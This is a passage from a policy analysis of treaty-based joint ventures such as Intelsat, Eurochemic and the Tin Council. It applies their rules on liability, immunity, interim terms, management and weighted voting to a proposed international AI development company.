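A dispute over the Arab Organization for Industrialization led to the opposite answer, at least for a while. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates founded the organisation in 1975 to build an arms industry, and it agreed with the British manufacturer Westland to make helicopters in Egypt. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, the other three members withdrew and declared the organisation finished, while Egypt kept it going under Egyptian law. Westland began arbitration against the organisation and all four states.

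In 1984 the arbitrators decided that they could hear the claim against the states. The founding documents did not exclude the members' liability, and the arbitrators reasoned that states that go into business together are responsible for the resulting obligations. Egypt challenged the decision in the Swiss courts, since the arbitration had its seat in Geneva. It won, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court confirmed the result in 1988. The judges thought the organisation was so independent of its founders that its signature on an arbitration clause did not bind Egypt. The ruling helped only Egypt because the other three states were not part of the challenge.

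In both disputes, the founders had written no clear rule on members' liability, so the English judges and the arbitrators had to supply one, and they reached opposite answers. Most later opinion has followed the English judges. In 1995 the Institute of International Law concluded that states are not liable for an organisation's debts merely because they are members. But the Institute is a learned society, and the founders of a trillion-dollar venture should not rely on its resolution when one sentence in their own statutes would settle the matter. The statutes of the European Investment Fund (EIF) include such a sentence, under which no member is liable for the fund's obligations by reason of its membership.

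Limited liability makes lenders more cautious, so founders who want cheap credit may prefer to offer some backing. At Intelsat, a Signatory that gave notice to leave still had to pay its share of earlier commitments, and of liabilities arising from earlier acts or omissions, unless the board excused it. Such a rule helps an organisation that is willing to collect from its members, but creditors cannot count on it, as the failed request for a receiver in London shows. Eurofima's founders gave lenders stronger backing, because each state guarantees its own railway's obligations to the company.

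### A separate legal category?

Lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether these companies are a distinct kind of legal person. Wolfgang Friedmann's article *International Public Corporations* (1943) considered using the public corporation, a body with its own management and accounts that many countries already had at home, for tasks that cross borders. H. T. Adam's *Les établissements publics internationaux* (1957) named the group after the établissement public of French administrative law, a body with its own legal personality that provides a public service. The name suggests that a treaty company is to its founding states what a port authority is to its government. Angelo Piero Sereni's Hague lectures of 1959 dealt with international economic institutions and the national laws they encounter.

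There is some case for a separate legal category, because the BIS and Eurochemic had shareholders, which international organisations normally lack, and no single parliament could rewrite their founding documents, as it could for a normal company. But the label doesn't settle any of the questions that come up in a dispute. No general body of international company law defines when a director is negligent or a dividend unlawful, which is why Eurochemic needed Belgian law as a fallback and Eurofima needed Swiss law. The arbitrators in the BIS share dispute decided the case without a new category. They classed the bank as an unusual international organisation and worked from its founding documents.

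The sceptics seem right for practical purposes. Calling the Tin Council an international public corporation would not have settled who owed its bankers money. The term is still a useful reminder that the people drafting a treaty have to supply rules that national company law would otherwise provide.

### The Enterprise

The history of the Enterprise shows that good drafting isn't enough. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for the Enterprise to mine the deep seabed on behalf of all countries. It has no shareholders and belongs to the International Seabed Authority, the organisation in Jamaica that regulates mining beyond national waters. The convention's drafters dealt with most of the questions that caused trouble for the Tin Council. The Enterprise is to follow sound commercial principles, and states are not liable for its debts merely because they are members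 of the Authority. People can sue it in countries where it has an office, makes contracts or otherwise does business, but they cannot seize its property before a final judgment.

Under the original plan, governments would have paid for the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and guarantees, and private mining companies would have had to share technology with it. The United States and other industrial countries objected, and a second agreement, in 1994, removed both obligations. Under that agreement, the Authority's secretariat carries out the Enterprise's functions until it can operate independently, and the Enterprise, which has never mined anything, must start with joint ventures.

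This precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to create an AI venture on behalf of humanity and recruit the leading powers afterwards. The countries with the money and technology had little reason to build a competitor to their own companies, and carefully writing the annex did not change that.

### Immunity for an AI company

A joint AI company would have good reasons to want protection from its host country. Suppose it trains its models in Texas. If it had no immunity, an American court could order it to hand over the model weights as evidence or to halt a training run during a lawsuit. Congress could tax it heavily, and a future administration could requisition the data centre. Foreign members would then have paid for an asset that the host controls. Under the URENCO form, they would have few legal defences beyond the supervising treaty and the constitutional protections the host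 gives every company.

The same immunity would protect the company from lawsuits by people it injures, such as hospital patients given the wrong doses by a faulty model, or residents of a city whose power grid failed after someone stole the weights. Victims of international organisations have had little success in court. United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. The US Supreme Court allowed less immunity in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), in which farmers and fishermen in India sued a World Bank body that had lent money for a local coal power station. They said that the plant had ruined their livelihoods. The court held that the American statute on international organisations gives such organisations only the immunity of a foreign government, which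 doesn't cover many commercial activities. The plaintiffs still lost, because lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India.

That ruling wouldn't necessarily help the victims of an AI company, since its founders could write a broader immunity into the treaty. European host countries would have less freedom to grant one. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), but it gave weight to whether the people suing had a reasonable alternative way to pursue their claim.

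Eurochemic's convention offers a better model than either full immunity or none. It dealt separately with protecting the assets that mattered to members and with whether outsiders could sue. An AI treaty could do the same by treating the weights as inviolable archives and barring any seizure of the data centres, while still allowing claims against the company for injury and breach of contract. It could also preserve a right of entry for safety inspectors. Evidence would be the hard part, because a claimant may need to examine a model to prove that it was defective, and the founders will not want to give a court copies of the weights. It might be enough to have a panel of security-cleared experts test the model on the company's premises.

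A clause of this kind would make it plainly unlawful for a host government to seize the weights and would give the other members a legal claim, but it would not physically stop a determined government. Data centres in several countries would probably protect the other members more.

MacAskill's proposal to hire existing labs further complicates the choice of legal form. If the treaty organisation is immune and its contractor is an ordinary American company, anyone harmed will sue the contractor. The contractor will then ask for immunity too, or for a promise that the members will cover its losses. The founders should settle this before signing the contract, while they can still choose another lab.

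The member states also need to decide where compensation would come from. A company can be open to lawsuits and still have too little money to pay for a catastrophe, and limited liability would then leave the victims with the loss. European governments faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, they made reactor operators liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, and required them to carry insurance. An AI company could have a similar scheme, with the member states paying above the insured amount in proportion to their shares. Because they would take most of the profits and control how much risk the company ran, they should probably bear these losses rather than leave them to outsiders, though their finance ministries would dislike such an open-ended commitment.

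## Starting quickly with interim terms and an appointed manager

When Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, nobody in the US government had worked out what an international satellite venture would look like. The Act called for a commercial system built with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable", with a private corporation representing the United States (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*), but it specified very little about how the other countries would take part. William Gilbert Carter, for about a year the only State Department official working on the subject full-time, recalled starting from nothing (Seavey 1985, *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*). Two years after the Act passed, governments were signing the agreements.

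Most of these dates come from a chronology that COMSAT, the American company at the centre of the venture, published for its tenth anniversary.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1962 | Congress passes the Communications Satellite Act |
| October 1962 | First talks, with Britain and Canada |
| February 1963 | Comsat comes into existence |
| April 1964 | Comsat orders a satellite from Hughes Aircraft |
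| June 1964 | Comsat sells its shares |
| August 1964 | Interim arrangements open for signature and enter into force |
| April 1965 | NASA launches the first satellite, Early Bird |
| February 1969 | Conference on permanent terms opens in Washington |
| July 1969 | Service over the Indian Ocean completes global coverage |
| August 1971 | Definitive agreements open for signature |
| February 1973 | Definitive agreements enter into force |
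| 1979 | Last year of the transition from Comsat's management |

The diplomacy behind Intelsat was more impressive than the engineering, which fell behind schedule. The founders had aimed for global coverage in late 1967 but reached it at least eighteen months late, after one satellite missed its orbit in 1966 and a rocket veered off course in 1968.

### How the founders saved time

Some State Department officials wanted to negotiate through a body like the United Nations, with one vote per country. Carter and his colleagues thought that would turn into a debating society. They chose to negotiate with the countries whose telephone traffic the system needed to cover its costs, which meant Western Europe and Canada, and later Japan and Australia. According to Forethought, the Americans also wanted Canada, Japan and Australia in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

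Britain and Canada asked for talks within weeks of the Act. Some American officials wanted to refuse because they had nothing to say. Carter instead wrote a position paper and got about fourteen agencies to approve it before any of them had a settled view to defend. He thought at least two years passed before all of them cleared another paper on the subject. *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015) dates the talks to 29–31 October 1962.

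The partners also knew each other before Intelsat began. Leonard Jaffe, who ran NASA's communications satellite work, said in Seavey's *Interview with Leonard Jaffe* (1985) that NASA's cooperative programme had first brought them together. According to NASA, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan already had ground stations when Early Bird launched. An AI venture could get a similar head start if its members had already run joint safety tests or shared a computing cluster.

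The Europeans decided to negotiate as a bloc. American telephone companies and Philip Graham, who chaired the provisional board that set up Comsat, had favoured separate deals with each country, which was how the companies had always arranged undersea cables. Carter toured Europe in November 1962, and the governments there concluded that separate deals would leave each of them in a weak position against the United States. By the Rome talks of February 1964 they had a single spokesman, the Italian diplomat Ortona. This spared the Americans a dozen parallel negotiations, though some of that work passed to Ortona, who had to settle the arguments within his own group.

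The split between a treaty for governments and an operating agreement for telecommunications bodies also helped, and Carter thought the reasons were mainly psychological. Foreign ministries and telephone authorities distrusted each other, and now each had its own document to sign. The American delegation was divided the same way, with a State Department spokesman for the treaty and a Comsat spokesman for the operating agreement.

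European governments consented mainly because the terms were called "interim". Their companies were years behind and hoped to catch up, so they didn't want to sign anything permanent. The text, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), left open which satellites would follow the first and whether there would ever be a permanent organisation. It also left out the rules for settling legal disputes, which the members were supposed to agree on within three months. An arbitration agreement opened for signature only in June 1965 and still wasn't in force when the British text went to press.

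Intelsat's founders also did not have to build an organisation, because the members owned the satellites jointly, in undivided shares, and Comsat signed the contracts. Two governments were enough to bring the agreement into force, and others could apply it provisionally while their parliaments considered it. Eurochemic's convention, by contrast, could not take effect until governments had ratified it.

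Comsat ordered Early Bird four months before there was a treaty. Each partner that joined had four weeks to pay its share of what Comsat had already spent, with interest, and had to accept Comsat's existing contracts. Engineers could therefore build the satellite while diplomats negotiated. The US government also pressed AT&T and the European telephone authorities to commit to using 150 circuits, though they took only 60 at first.

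Comsat bore the risk that no partners would join, and it could do so because its share sale raised enough money to build a first system alone. Carter regarded the size of the sale as partly a bargaining ploy, since Comsat could tell Britain that it didn't need British money. But Comsat's leverage was limited because it still needed British telephone calls.

The agreements nearly fell through in June 1964, according to Richard Colino, then a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator. Comsat still had a provisional board, and some directors wanted to leave the agreements to an elected one. In Seavey's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985), he says the government sent National Guard planes to collect enough directors for a vote, and that Comsat's chairman, Leo Welch, threatened to resign along with the company's president unless the board approved.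 Colino wasn't in the room, and Carter, who by this account was sitting outside it, didn't mention the episode in his own interview. Still, the story suggests that a private partner can hold up a treaty as easily as a parliament can.

### Comsat's three roles

Congress designed Comsat as a private company. It sold half of its ten million shares to the public and half to 163 communications carriers (telephone and telegraph companies). Public shareholders elected six of the fifteen directors, the carriers elected six, and the US president appointed three. AT&T, which had wanted to build a global system itself, still owned about 2.9 million shares at the end of 1972.

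Comsat held the American share of Intelsat, which was 61 per cent when the agreement was signed. This made it by far the largest owner, ahead of the British Post Office with 8.4 per cent. The agreement also named Comsat as manager of the whole system. Comsat drew up the annual programme and budget, recommended which satellites to buy, picked contractors and operated the equipment. A committee of the larger shareholders set general policy and had to approve launches and any contract above $500,000.

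The argument for a single manager is mainly that it saves time. An existing company can hire, borrow and sign contracts from the first day, while an international secretariat first needs staff rules, a budget and a headquarters. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) includes an argument that Comsat's management of Intelsat had worked and could continue. On Intelsat's behalf, Comsat had leased tracking stations in Italy and Australia, bought the fourth generation of satellites, and allotted satellite capacity to users.

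Comsat's results support this. By its tenth anniversary the network served 49 countries directly. But Comsat did not run smoothly at first. When Colino joined in March 1965, a few weeks before the Early Bird launch, he found no desk waiting for him and no personnel department. He also thought neither the chairman nor the president knew how to run a communications business. Hughes built Early Bird and NASA launched it, so they deserve much of the credit for the early success.

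The other members complained about Comsat's power. Carter said that the Europeans feared permanent domination by American technology and didn't want to make Comsat "really number one" indefinitely. As manager, Comsat recommended a satellite or a contractor, and as the largest owner it then voted on its own recommendation, with what Colino called an absolute veto. Colino's first job at Comsat was to coordinate its positions as manager and as investor, which the company was treating as one for the time being.

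The Europeans also asked for a yearly meeting where every country would have an equal voice and could raise any issue. Welch refused, although Comsat would have given up very little by agreeing. Carter came to think that such a meeting, even without any power to make decisions, would have made the later renegotiation somewhat less heated.

The agreement did give the smaller members some protection. Comsat could not approve its own management fee with its own votes. Members could inspect its accounts, ask for information, and nominate technicians to help assess designs, though Comsat had to agree to the choice of technicians. But the committee could not dismiss Comsat as manager, because the governments had named it in the treaty. Europeans had considered this kind of arrangement before. Slotten cites a proposal from October 1963 to have Comsat manage the system under an administrative council.

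Even the US government sometimes struggled to control Comsat. Shortly before the share sale, Welch refused to send his negotiator to a drafting session in London unless the negotiator led the delegation. Officials drafted a comment telling the financial regulator reviewing the sale that Comsat was refusing to continue the talks, so there was no prospect of an international agreement. They read it to Welch over the telephone, and he gave in.

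### Choosing the satellites

AT&T's medium-altitude satellites would have moved across the sky, so each ground station would have needed one antenna to follow the satellite in use, a second to catch the next as it rose, and possibly a third as a spare. A geostationary satellite stays in place, so one fixed antenna is enough. Carter had come from the American aid agency and saw that poor countries could never afford AT&T's version. He suspected that some European telephone authorities liked it for that reason. Calls between rich and poor countries passed through London and Paris, which brought in money, political influence and commercial intelligence.

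AT&T said that the alternative, geostationary satellites, would ruin telephone conversations because of the delay as a signal traveled about 22,300 miles up and the same distance down. Colino recalled that studies by ITT, TRW and Lockheed also came out against them.

In autumn 1963, governments met in Geneva to allocate radio frequencies for satellites. The American delegation ran a telephone line from the conference to a US Navy ship in Spain, which relayed calls to New York through Syncom, NASA's experimental geostationary satellite. The Americans invited delegates to call their ambassadors at the United Nations. The heads of several national telephone services were present and could judge the quality for themselves, which Carter believed settled the matter.

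The decision was probably more gradual than that. The FCC let Comsat order Early Bird because it seemed a worthwhile experiment, and the 1964 agreement specified a geostationary orbit only for the first phase. Still, Early Bird worked, and later generations up to the early 1970s were also geostationary.

Most of the American pressure came before Intelsat existed. Congress had given the job to the new company Comsat instead of AT&T, NASA had supplied the experimental satellite, and the FCC had approved the order. Comsat signed the contract with Hughes before Intelsat had a board, although the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission presents the purchase as a sign that the board was independent of AT&T. The partners therefore joined a venture that had already made its first big technical choice.

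The same could happen with AI if the leading country orders the chips and starts the first training run before its partners sign. It would then have made the first big technical choices alone. The partners' best time to ask for changes is before they sign, when they can still refuse to join.

### The price of interim terms

The 1964 agreement set a timetable for its own replacement. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the members were to aim for new terms by January 1970. The new terms had to protect existing investments, remain open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, and give all parties a chance to influence general policy.

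*Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* shows that American officials prepared early, as it contains a US paper on the permanent terms dated October 1967. The conference opened in February 1969 with nearly all of Intelsat's 68 members, a much larger group than the one that had negotiated in 1964. It met again in 1970, when Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis of a draft. The conference agreed on a text in May 1971. Two-thirds of the members then had to approve it, which took until December 1972. The definitive agreements entered into force in February 1973, three years late.

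Under the new terms, the United States lost its majority and regional satellite systems became more acceptable. Intelsat also took over its own management, in a transition that lasted until 1979.

The delay favoured the United States, because the interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them. Forethought says that the American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. They may not have dragged out the talks, since a conference of 68 countries is slow anyway, but they had little reason to hurry. By promising to renegotiate later, the United States secured eight and a half years on favourable terms and about fifteen years with Comsat as manager.

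### Appointing an AI company as manager

To start quickly, founders could appoint an existing AI company to run the venture. MacAskill's plan, described earlier, would hire one or more labs as contractors. Following the Comsat model more closely would mean also giving a lab the American share and votes, which seems a bad idea.

Comsat had been set up for this job and bought its satellites from other firms. An AI lab has its own products to sell and would train the model itself, so it would be manager, main supplier and competitor at once. It could keep its best researchers on its own models, or improve those models with what it learned from work the members paid for. The committee that supervised Comsat could compare bids from several satellite makers, but a committee supervising an AI lab might have to rely on the lab's own estimate of how much computing power a training run needed.

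A lab acting as manager would also be harder to replace than Comsat, whose handover took years even though the members already owned the satellites. A lab's ability to train models depends partly on what its staff know and on software it also uses for its other work. If the contract doesn't cover these, the members may own the model weights and still be unable to train the next model.

A new company with staff from several labs would have fewer conflicts of interest than an existing lab, but it would spend its first year or two getting set up, as Comsat did. If AGI seems close, the founders will probably prefer an existing lab as manager. They should then appoint it for a fixed term, let a different body hold the American share, and have the other members approve its fee. Engineers from member countries should work inside the project from the start, and the manager should not be able to veto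 who is chosen. It would also help to pay a second lab to check the first one's work and be ready to take over.

### When interim terms suit the leader

The United States accepted interim terms in 1964 because it expected its technical lead to shrink. It gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway, and in return it got the early decisions it cared about most. Forethought points out that the bargain looks worse to a leader that expects its advantage to grow. In that case, the other members' interests also change.

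| What both sides expect | The leader's interest | The other members' interest |
|---|---|---|
| The lead will shrink | Sign interim terms now and keep them going | Accept interim terms and renegotiate later |
| The lead will grow | Avoid lasting concessions and wait | Get permanent terms now |

AI could easily fall into the second row. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could become a very large one. The allies' main leverage is their place in the semiconductor supply chain, and Forethought notes that this could lose its value if the United States builds its own industry or acquires enough chips. A country such as the Netherlands would then be renegotiating after giving away its leverage.

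This is a problem for the draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 paper, because it may not require permanent terms until five years after AGI. By then the leading member might have little need for the others. A promise to renegotiate most benefits the side that expects to be stronger later, which in this case could be the United States.

The other members could protect themselves by writing the fallback into the founding treaty. For example, if there were no new agreement by a certain date, the leader's voting share would fall to a set level and the manager's appointment would end, so the leader would lose power by delaying. A leader that expects to pull ahead will resist such a clause, so the other members would need to ask for it while the venture still depends on their chips and machines.

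## Dividing shares and votes

The founders of a joint company have to settle how much each member pays and how many votes it gets. URENCO's three countries took equal thirds and decided by unanimity, which is manageable with three partners. Intelsat was open to almost every country, from the United States to Vatican City, so it needed a formula, and it based shares and votes on use. Under the permanent agreements, a member that accounted for 5 per cent of satellite use supplied 5 per cent of the capital, received 5 per cent of the return and had roughly 5 per cent of the votes on the board.

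### Measuring use

In 1964 there was no satellite traffic to measure, so Intelsat's founders estimated each country's use from its international telephone calls. Forethought notes that domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres also counted. This helped the United States, whose domestic calls included those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

From 1973 Intelsat set investment shares by actual use, under the operating agreement that accompanied the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*. It divided the charges each Signatory owed over six months by the number of days for which they were owed, and ignored Signatories with charges for fewer than 90 days. Measuring use in money rather than minutes let it add up telephone calls, television relays and leased lines. New shares took effect on 1 March each year and whenever a member joined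 or left.

Every Signatory had to hold a share of at least 0.05 per cent, even if it never used a satellite. A Signatory whose share was about to rise could ask to keep the old one, but only if others volunteered to take up the difference. Signatories could also volunteer to hold more than their use required. In 1993 the board let Signatories authorise other companies in their countries to invest, according to OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996). By the end of 1994 only two companies had invested this way: the British firm Cable & Wireless, with 3.66 per cent, and Chilesat, with 0.17 per cent.

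Because shares changed every year, members had to trade small pieces of Intelsat with each other. A paper in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) gives the example of a member with 3 per cent of the investment and 4 per cent of the use, which has to buy another 1 per cent. The final agreement set the price at book value (what the assets had cost, minus depreciation and debts), with a correction if Intelsat had paid its members too much or too little return. If the assets had cost $500 million, with $150 million of depreciation and $50 million of debts, the book value would be $300 million. The member would pay $3 million for its extra 1 per cent, and the money would go to members whose shares had fallen.

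### What a share cost and earned

The board decided when to call for capital, but the 1971 agreement capped the total of members' net contributions and Intelsat's outstanding contract commitments at $500 million. At that level, the minimum share would cost $250,000. The board could exceed the ceiling by up to 10 per cent on its own authority. Anything more needed the approval of the Meeting of Signatories, where each member had one vote.

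The founders had been more cautious in the 1964 agreements. They based their contributions on an estimate of $200 million, and a total above $300 million required a special conference. No member had to contribute beyond the estimate. If one declined to do so, the others could pay instead and take over part of its quota, the 1964 name for an investment share. A member that fell three months behind on required payments lost its rights until it paid.

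Intelsat charged enough to cover its running costs, repay the members' capital over time and pay them a return on it. The board had to set the rate of return as close as possible to the cost of money on world markets, after allowing for risk. Revenue went first to running costs and reserves, then to repaying capital and settling with members that had left, and only what remained went towards the return.

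Tying investment to use removed most of the conflict between heavy users, who would want low charges, and large investors, who would want a high return. Suppose one year's charges include $30 million for the return on capital. A member with 4 per cent of the use pays $1.2 million, and because it also has 4 per cent of the shares, it gets $1.2 million back. If the board doubles the rate, the member pays and receives twice as much and is no better or worse off. The rate mattered only to members whose shares differed from their use and to customers that were not members, which paid the same charges but received no return. According to the OECD, however, the Signatories themselves historically accounted for more than 90 per cent of use.

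Most Signatories could also make money by reselling satellite capacity, since they were usually the only sellers in their countries. European telephone authorities bought circuits from Intelsat for less than $400 a month and sold them for more than $6,000, although they had to pay for ground stations and land lines.

The formula had a weakness that became serious later, when members complained that it forced them to invest more just because they used more.

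### The votes in 1964

Hadshar and MacAskill's 2025 paper for Forethought puts the initial American vote at 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 per cent, but these figures are inconsistent. The 1964 agreement allowed newcomers up to 17 per cent in total and reduced the founders' quotas in proportion to make room for them, so a founder could lose at most 17 per cent of its original quota. If the United States had started with 60.1 per cent, it could have fallen to 49.9 per cent and lost its majority.

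The annex to the agreement, in the text published by the UK Foreign Office, lists the American quota as 61.0 per cent. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a legal note from the following year, gives the same figure, and the nineteen quotas add up to 100. The 60.1 is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped. The true minimum was 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent, so Hadshar and MacAskill are right that the United States could not lose its majority under the interim terms.

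| | Votes at the start, per cent | Votes if newcomers took the full 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone if the meeting had a quorum. To reach a quorum, it needed other members with a total of at least 8.5 votes to attend.

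For fourteen kinds of decision, including most of the important ones, the agreement required the largest member's number of votes plus at least 12.5 more. These decisions included the type of satellite, the budget, charges to users, large contracts, launches and the admission of new members. At the start, this meant 73.5 votes. The United States had 61 and the other members had 39 between them, so the United States could block any of these decisions but needed support from other members to pass one.

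Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5 votes, so at least 4 more had to come from Europe. Britain, with 8.4 votes, or France or West Germany, with 6.1 each, could have provided these alone, but Italy had only 2.2. Europe could therefore block a decision on the list, but only if none of its three largest members broke away. This gave the Europeans a reason to keep negotiating as a bloc after the treaty was signed.

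Europe could delay the global satellite system by sixty days but could not block it. If the committee had not agreed on the type of satellite by then, the requirement dropped from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5. The same applied to budgets, contracts and launches needed for the first satellites and for basic global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the United States could go ahead with only their support. On other items, such as charges to users and Comsat's fee as manager, the requirement stayed at 12.5 however long the members disagreed.

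Europe's veto was also weaker than it looked. The rule the Europeans had negotiated protected them against the members of 1964, but the requirement stayed at 12.5 votes, so the protection weakened as more countries joined. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they could combine with Canada, Australia and Japan to give the United States the votes it needed without any European support. If newcomers took the full 17 per cent, they could do it by themselves, although they were also free to side with Europe.

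The committee had to seek unanimity before voting, and according to Forethought it usually succeeded. The voting rules still mattered because members knew how a vote would turn out if they failed to agree.

### The board after 1973

The permanent agreements replaced the committee with a Board of Governors. Intelsat had 85 founding members by Katkin's count, but they wanted a board of around twenty. Each year the Meeting of Signatories set the minimum share that entitled a member to its own governor. Smaller members could combine their shares to reach that minimum. Any five or more members from the same region could also send a joint governor, however little they had invested, but the board could have no more than five such governors.

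A governor's votes were based on the part of the investment share that came from international traffic, or from domestic traffic across the sea or across exceptional natural barriers that land lines couldn't easily cross. Other domestic services counted towards the share but not the votes. If a country had a 6 per cent share and a third of that came from leasing satellite capacity for television within its own borders, it paid 6 per cent of the capital but had only 4 votes.

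The other adjustment capped each governor's vote at 40 per cent of the votes represented on the board and divided any excess equally among the other governors. If the largest member had 46 per cent and there were twenty other governors, each of them would receive an extra 0.3 per cent. This would make little difference to a governor with 10 per cent, but it would raise one with 0.5 per cent to 0.8. The cap did not apply to capital, so the largest member would still have to pay 46 per cent of it.

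If the governors couldn't agree unanimously, there were two ways to pass a decision of substance:

- at least four governors in favour, with at least two-thirds of the votes
- all the governors but three in favour, however many votes they had

A member with 40 per cent of the votes could always prevent a two-thirds majority, since the others had only 60 per cent. But if the others all agreed, they could outvote it by the other route, which counted governors regardless of how many votes each held. On a board of 24, this route required 21 governors. To block it, the large member needed three allies, which left only 20 governors in favour. Those allies could have very few votes.

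The large member also needed at least three more governors and another 26.7 per cent of the votes to pass a proposal. Because four governors had to agree, two or three big members could not run Intelsat between them, even with two-thirds of the votes.

A group normally needed at least four governors and more than a third of the votes to vote a proposal down, so neither three large members nor a dozen small ones with 10 per cent of the votes between them could do it. But the dozen could sometimes prevent a vote by staying away, because a quorum required either a majority of the governors, with at least two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors. On a board of 24, twelve absences left the meeting one governor short of a majority.

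Under the 1964 interim agreement, nothing could pass over American opposition, but this permanent arrangement let a measure pass if almost no other member sided with the United States. The United States could have kept the old terms in force by refusing to sign. It held over half the quotas, and according to the treaty text from the United Nations, the new terms could take effect only after approval by two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas.

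### One member, one vote

Intelsat weighted votes by use only on its board. In the Assembly of Parties, where governments met, and in the Meeting of Signatories, where investors met, every member had one vote. Substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those present and voting. The agreement explicitly gives each Signatory one vote, although Hadshar and MacAskill's table of the 1971 structure shows weighted votes in the Meeting of Signatories.

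| | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | One per state | Amending the treaty, confirming the director general, recommending general policy |
| Meeting of Signatories | One per Signatory | Raising the capital ceiling, general rules on charges and capacity, amending the operating agreement |
| Board of Governors | By use, up to 40 per cent | Budgets, contracts, charges, satellites |

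The difference mattered for decisions about money. In a Meeting of ninety Signatories where the sixty smallest each had the minimum share, those sixty would own 3 per cent of Intelsat but have two-thirds of the votes, enough to approve a higher capital ceiling that the other thirty would mostly have to pay for. The large investors were protected because the Meeting could raise the ceiling only if the board recommended it. A proposal to raise more capital therefore needed the support of the members who would pay most of it, and then of a large majority of all members. The general rules on charges and capacity also needed the board's recommendation.

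Thirty-one of those ninety members could have stopped an expansion that the board wanted, even if their combined investment was less than 2 per cent. This was tolerable for a satellite network because $500 million was enough to begin with and the board could go somewhat above that. It would be much more dangerous for an AI developer, because Belfield expects the cost of a training run to rise about tenfold with each generation of model. Any fixed ceiling would soon be too low, and a third of the members could then delay the next model or demand something in return for approving it.

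A vote on capital is a poor way to control safety because it comes before anyone has trained the model, when there is least evidence about what it can do. Some people would still welcome such a vote, since it gives countries with little money a way to slow the project down.

The Assembly had less power than its title of "principal organ" suggests. On general policy it could only give its views, which the board had to consider but did not have to follow. The board needed the Assembly's confirmation to appoint a director general, but could dismiss one for cause without anyone else's approval.

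### The American share after 1973

The American share fell a long way after the interim period, though not steadily. By 1996 Comsat's investment was 19 per cent, still the largest of 139 members, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports a rise of about two percentage points in a single year. In 1999, 22 per cent of Intelsat's traffic went to or from the United States, and Katkin puts Comsat's share of the capital, ownership and board votes at about the same level. (Strictly, any part of this that came from purely domestic services would have carried no votes.)

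With a 22 per cent share, the United States was no longer affected by the cap and could no longer block a two-thirds majority alone. To block a decision, it needed three or more other governors with over 11.3 per cent of the votes between them. With a 19 per cent share, it would have needed allies with over 14.3 per cent. Finding allies shouldn't have been hard on most issues, and Comsat told GAO that Intelsat typically worked by consensus.

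Members did not have to negotiate this decline, because the formula they had agreed on in 1971 transferred shares every March to other countries as their part of the traffic grew. Those countries paid the United States for the shares they received. Governments find it very hard to agree to take votes away from a powerful member, as the long-running argument over seats on the UN Security Council shows. Intelsat's formula made most changes in voting power without a new agreement.

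### MacAskill's percentages

MacAskill's 2026 proposal for Forethought borrows Intelsat's weighted voting but not its practice of tying shares to use. The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be offered for sale in stages to other members, including companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes.

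Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone, but major ones need two-thirds of the votes. If countries bought the whole 23 per cent and every country's equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders together would have barely enough, bringing the total to 67 per cent. If one average-sized founder refused, the United States would need votes from non-founders.

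The result changes if companies buy the 23 per cent, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. The United States then holds 52 of the 77 per cent of equity that can vote, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and can pass a two-thirds vote alone. It reaches the two-thirds threshold once companies own 22 per cent of the equity.

It could happen sooner if the 10 per cent reserve also carries no votes. MacAskill says votes depend on equity, which suggests that the reserve does carry them, but he lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, and many of the countries receiving the reserve wouldn't be members. He also limits the board to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If every country were in good standing, India would get about 0.9 per cent from the reserve, and most countries would get far less.

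| Who owns the 23 per cent | US votes if the reserve votes, per cent | US votes if it doesn't, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8 | 66.2 |
| Companies | 67.5 | 77.6 |

If the reserve has no votes, the United States reaches two-thirds once companies own 12 of the 23 per cent. That seems quite likely because the plan is supposed to raise enormous amounts of money, and technology companies and pension funds have more to invest than most finance ministries.

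The problem would be worse at the start, because the 23 per cent would go on sale in stages and unsold shares presumably can't vote. Until other countries bought some, the United States would therefore have at least 67.5 per cent of the votes. In that period the venture would choose a lab and decide what values to train into its models, both of which are major decisions.

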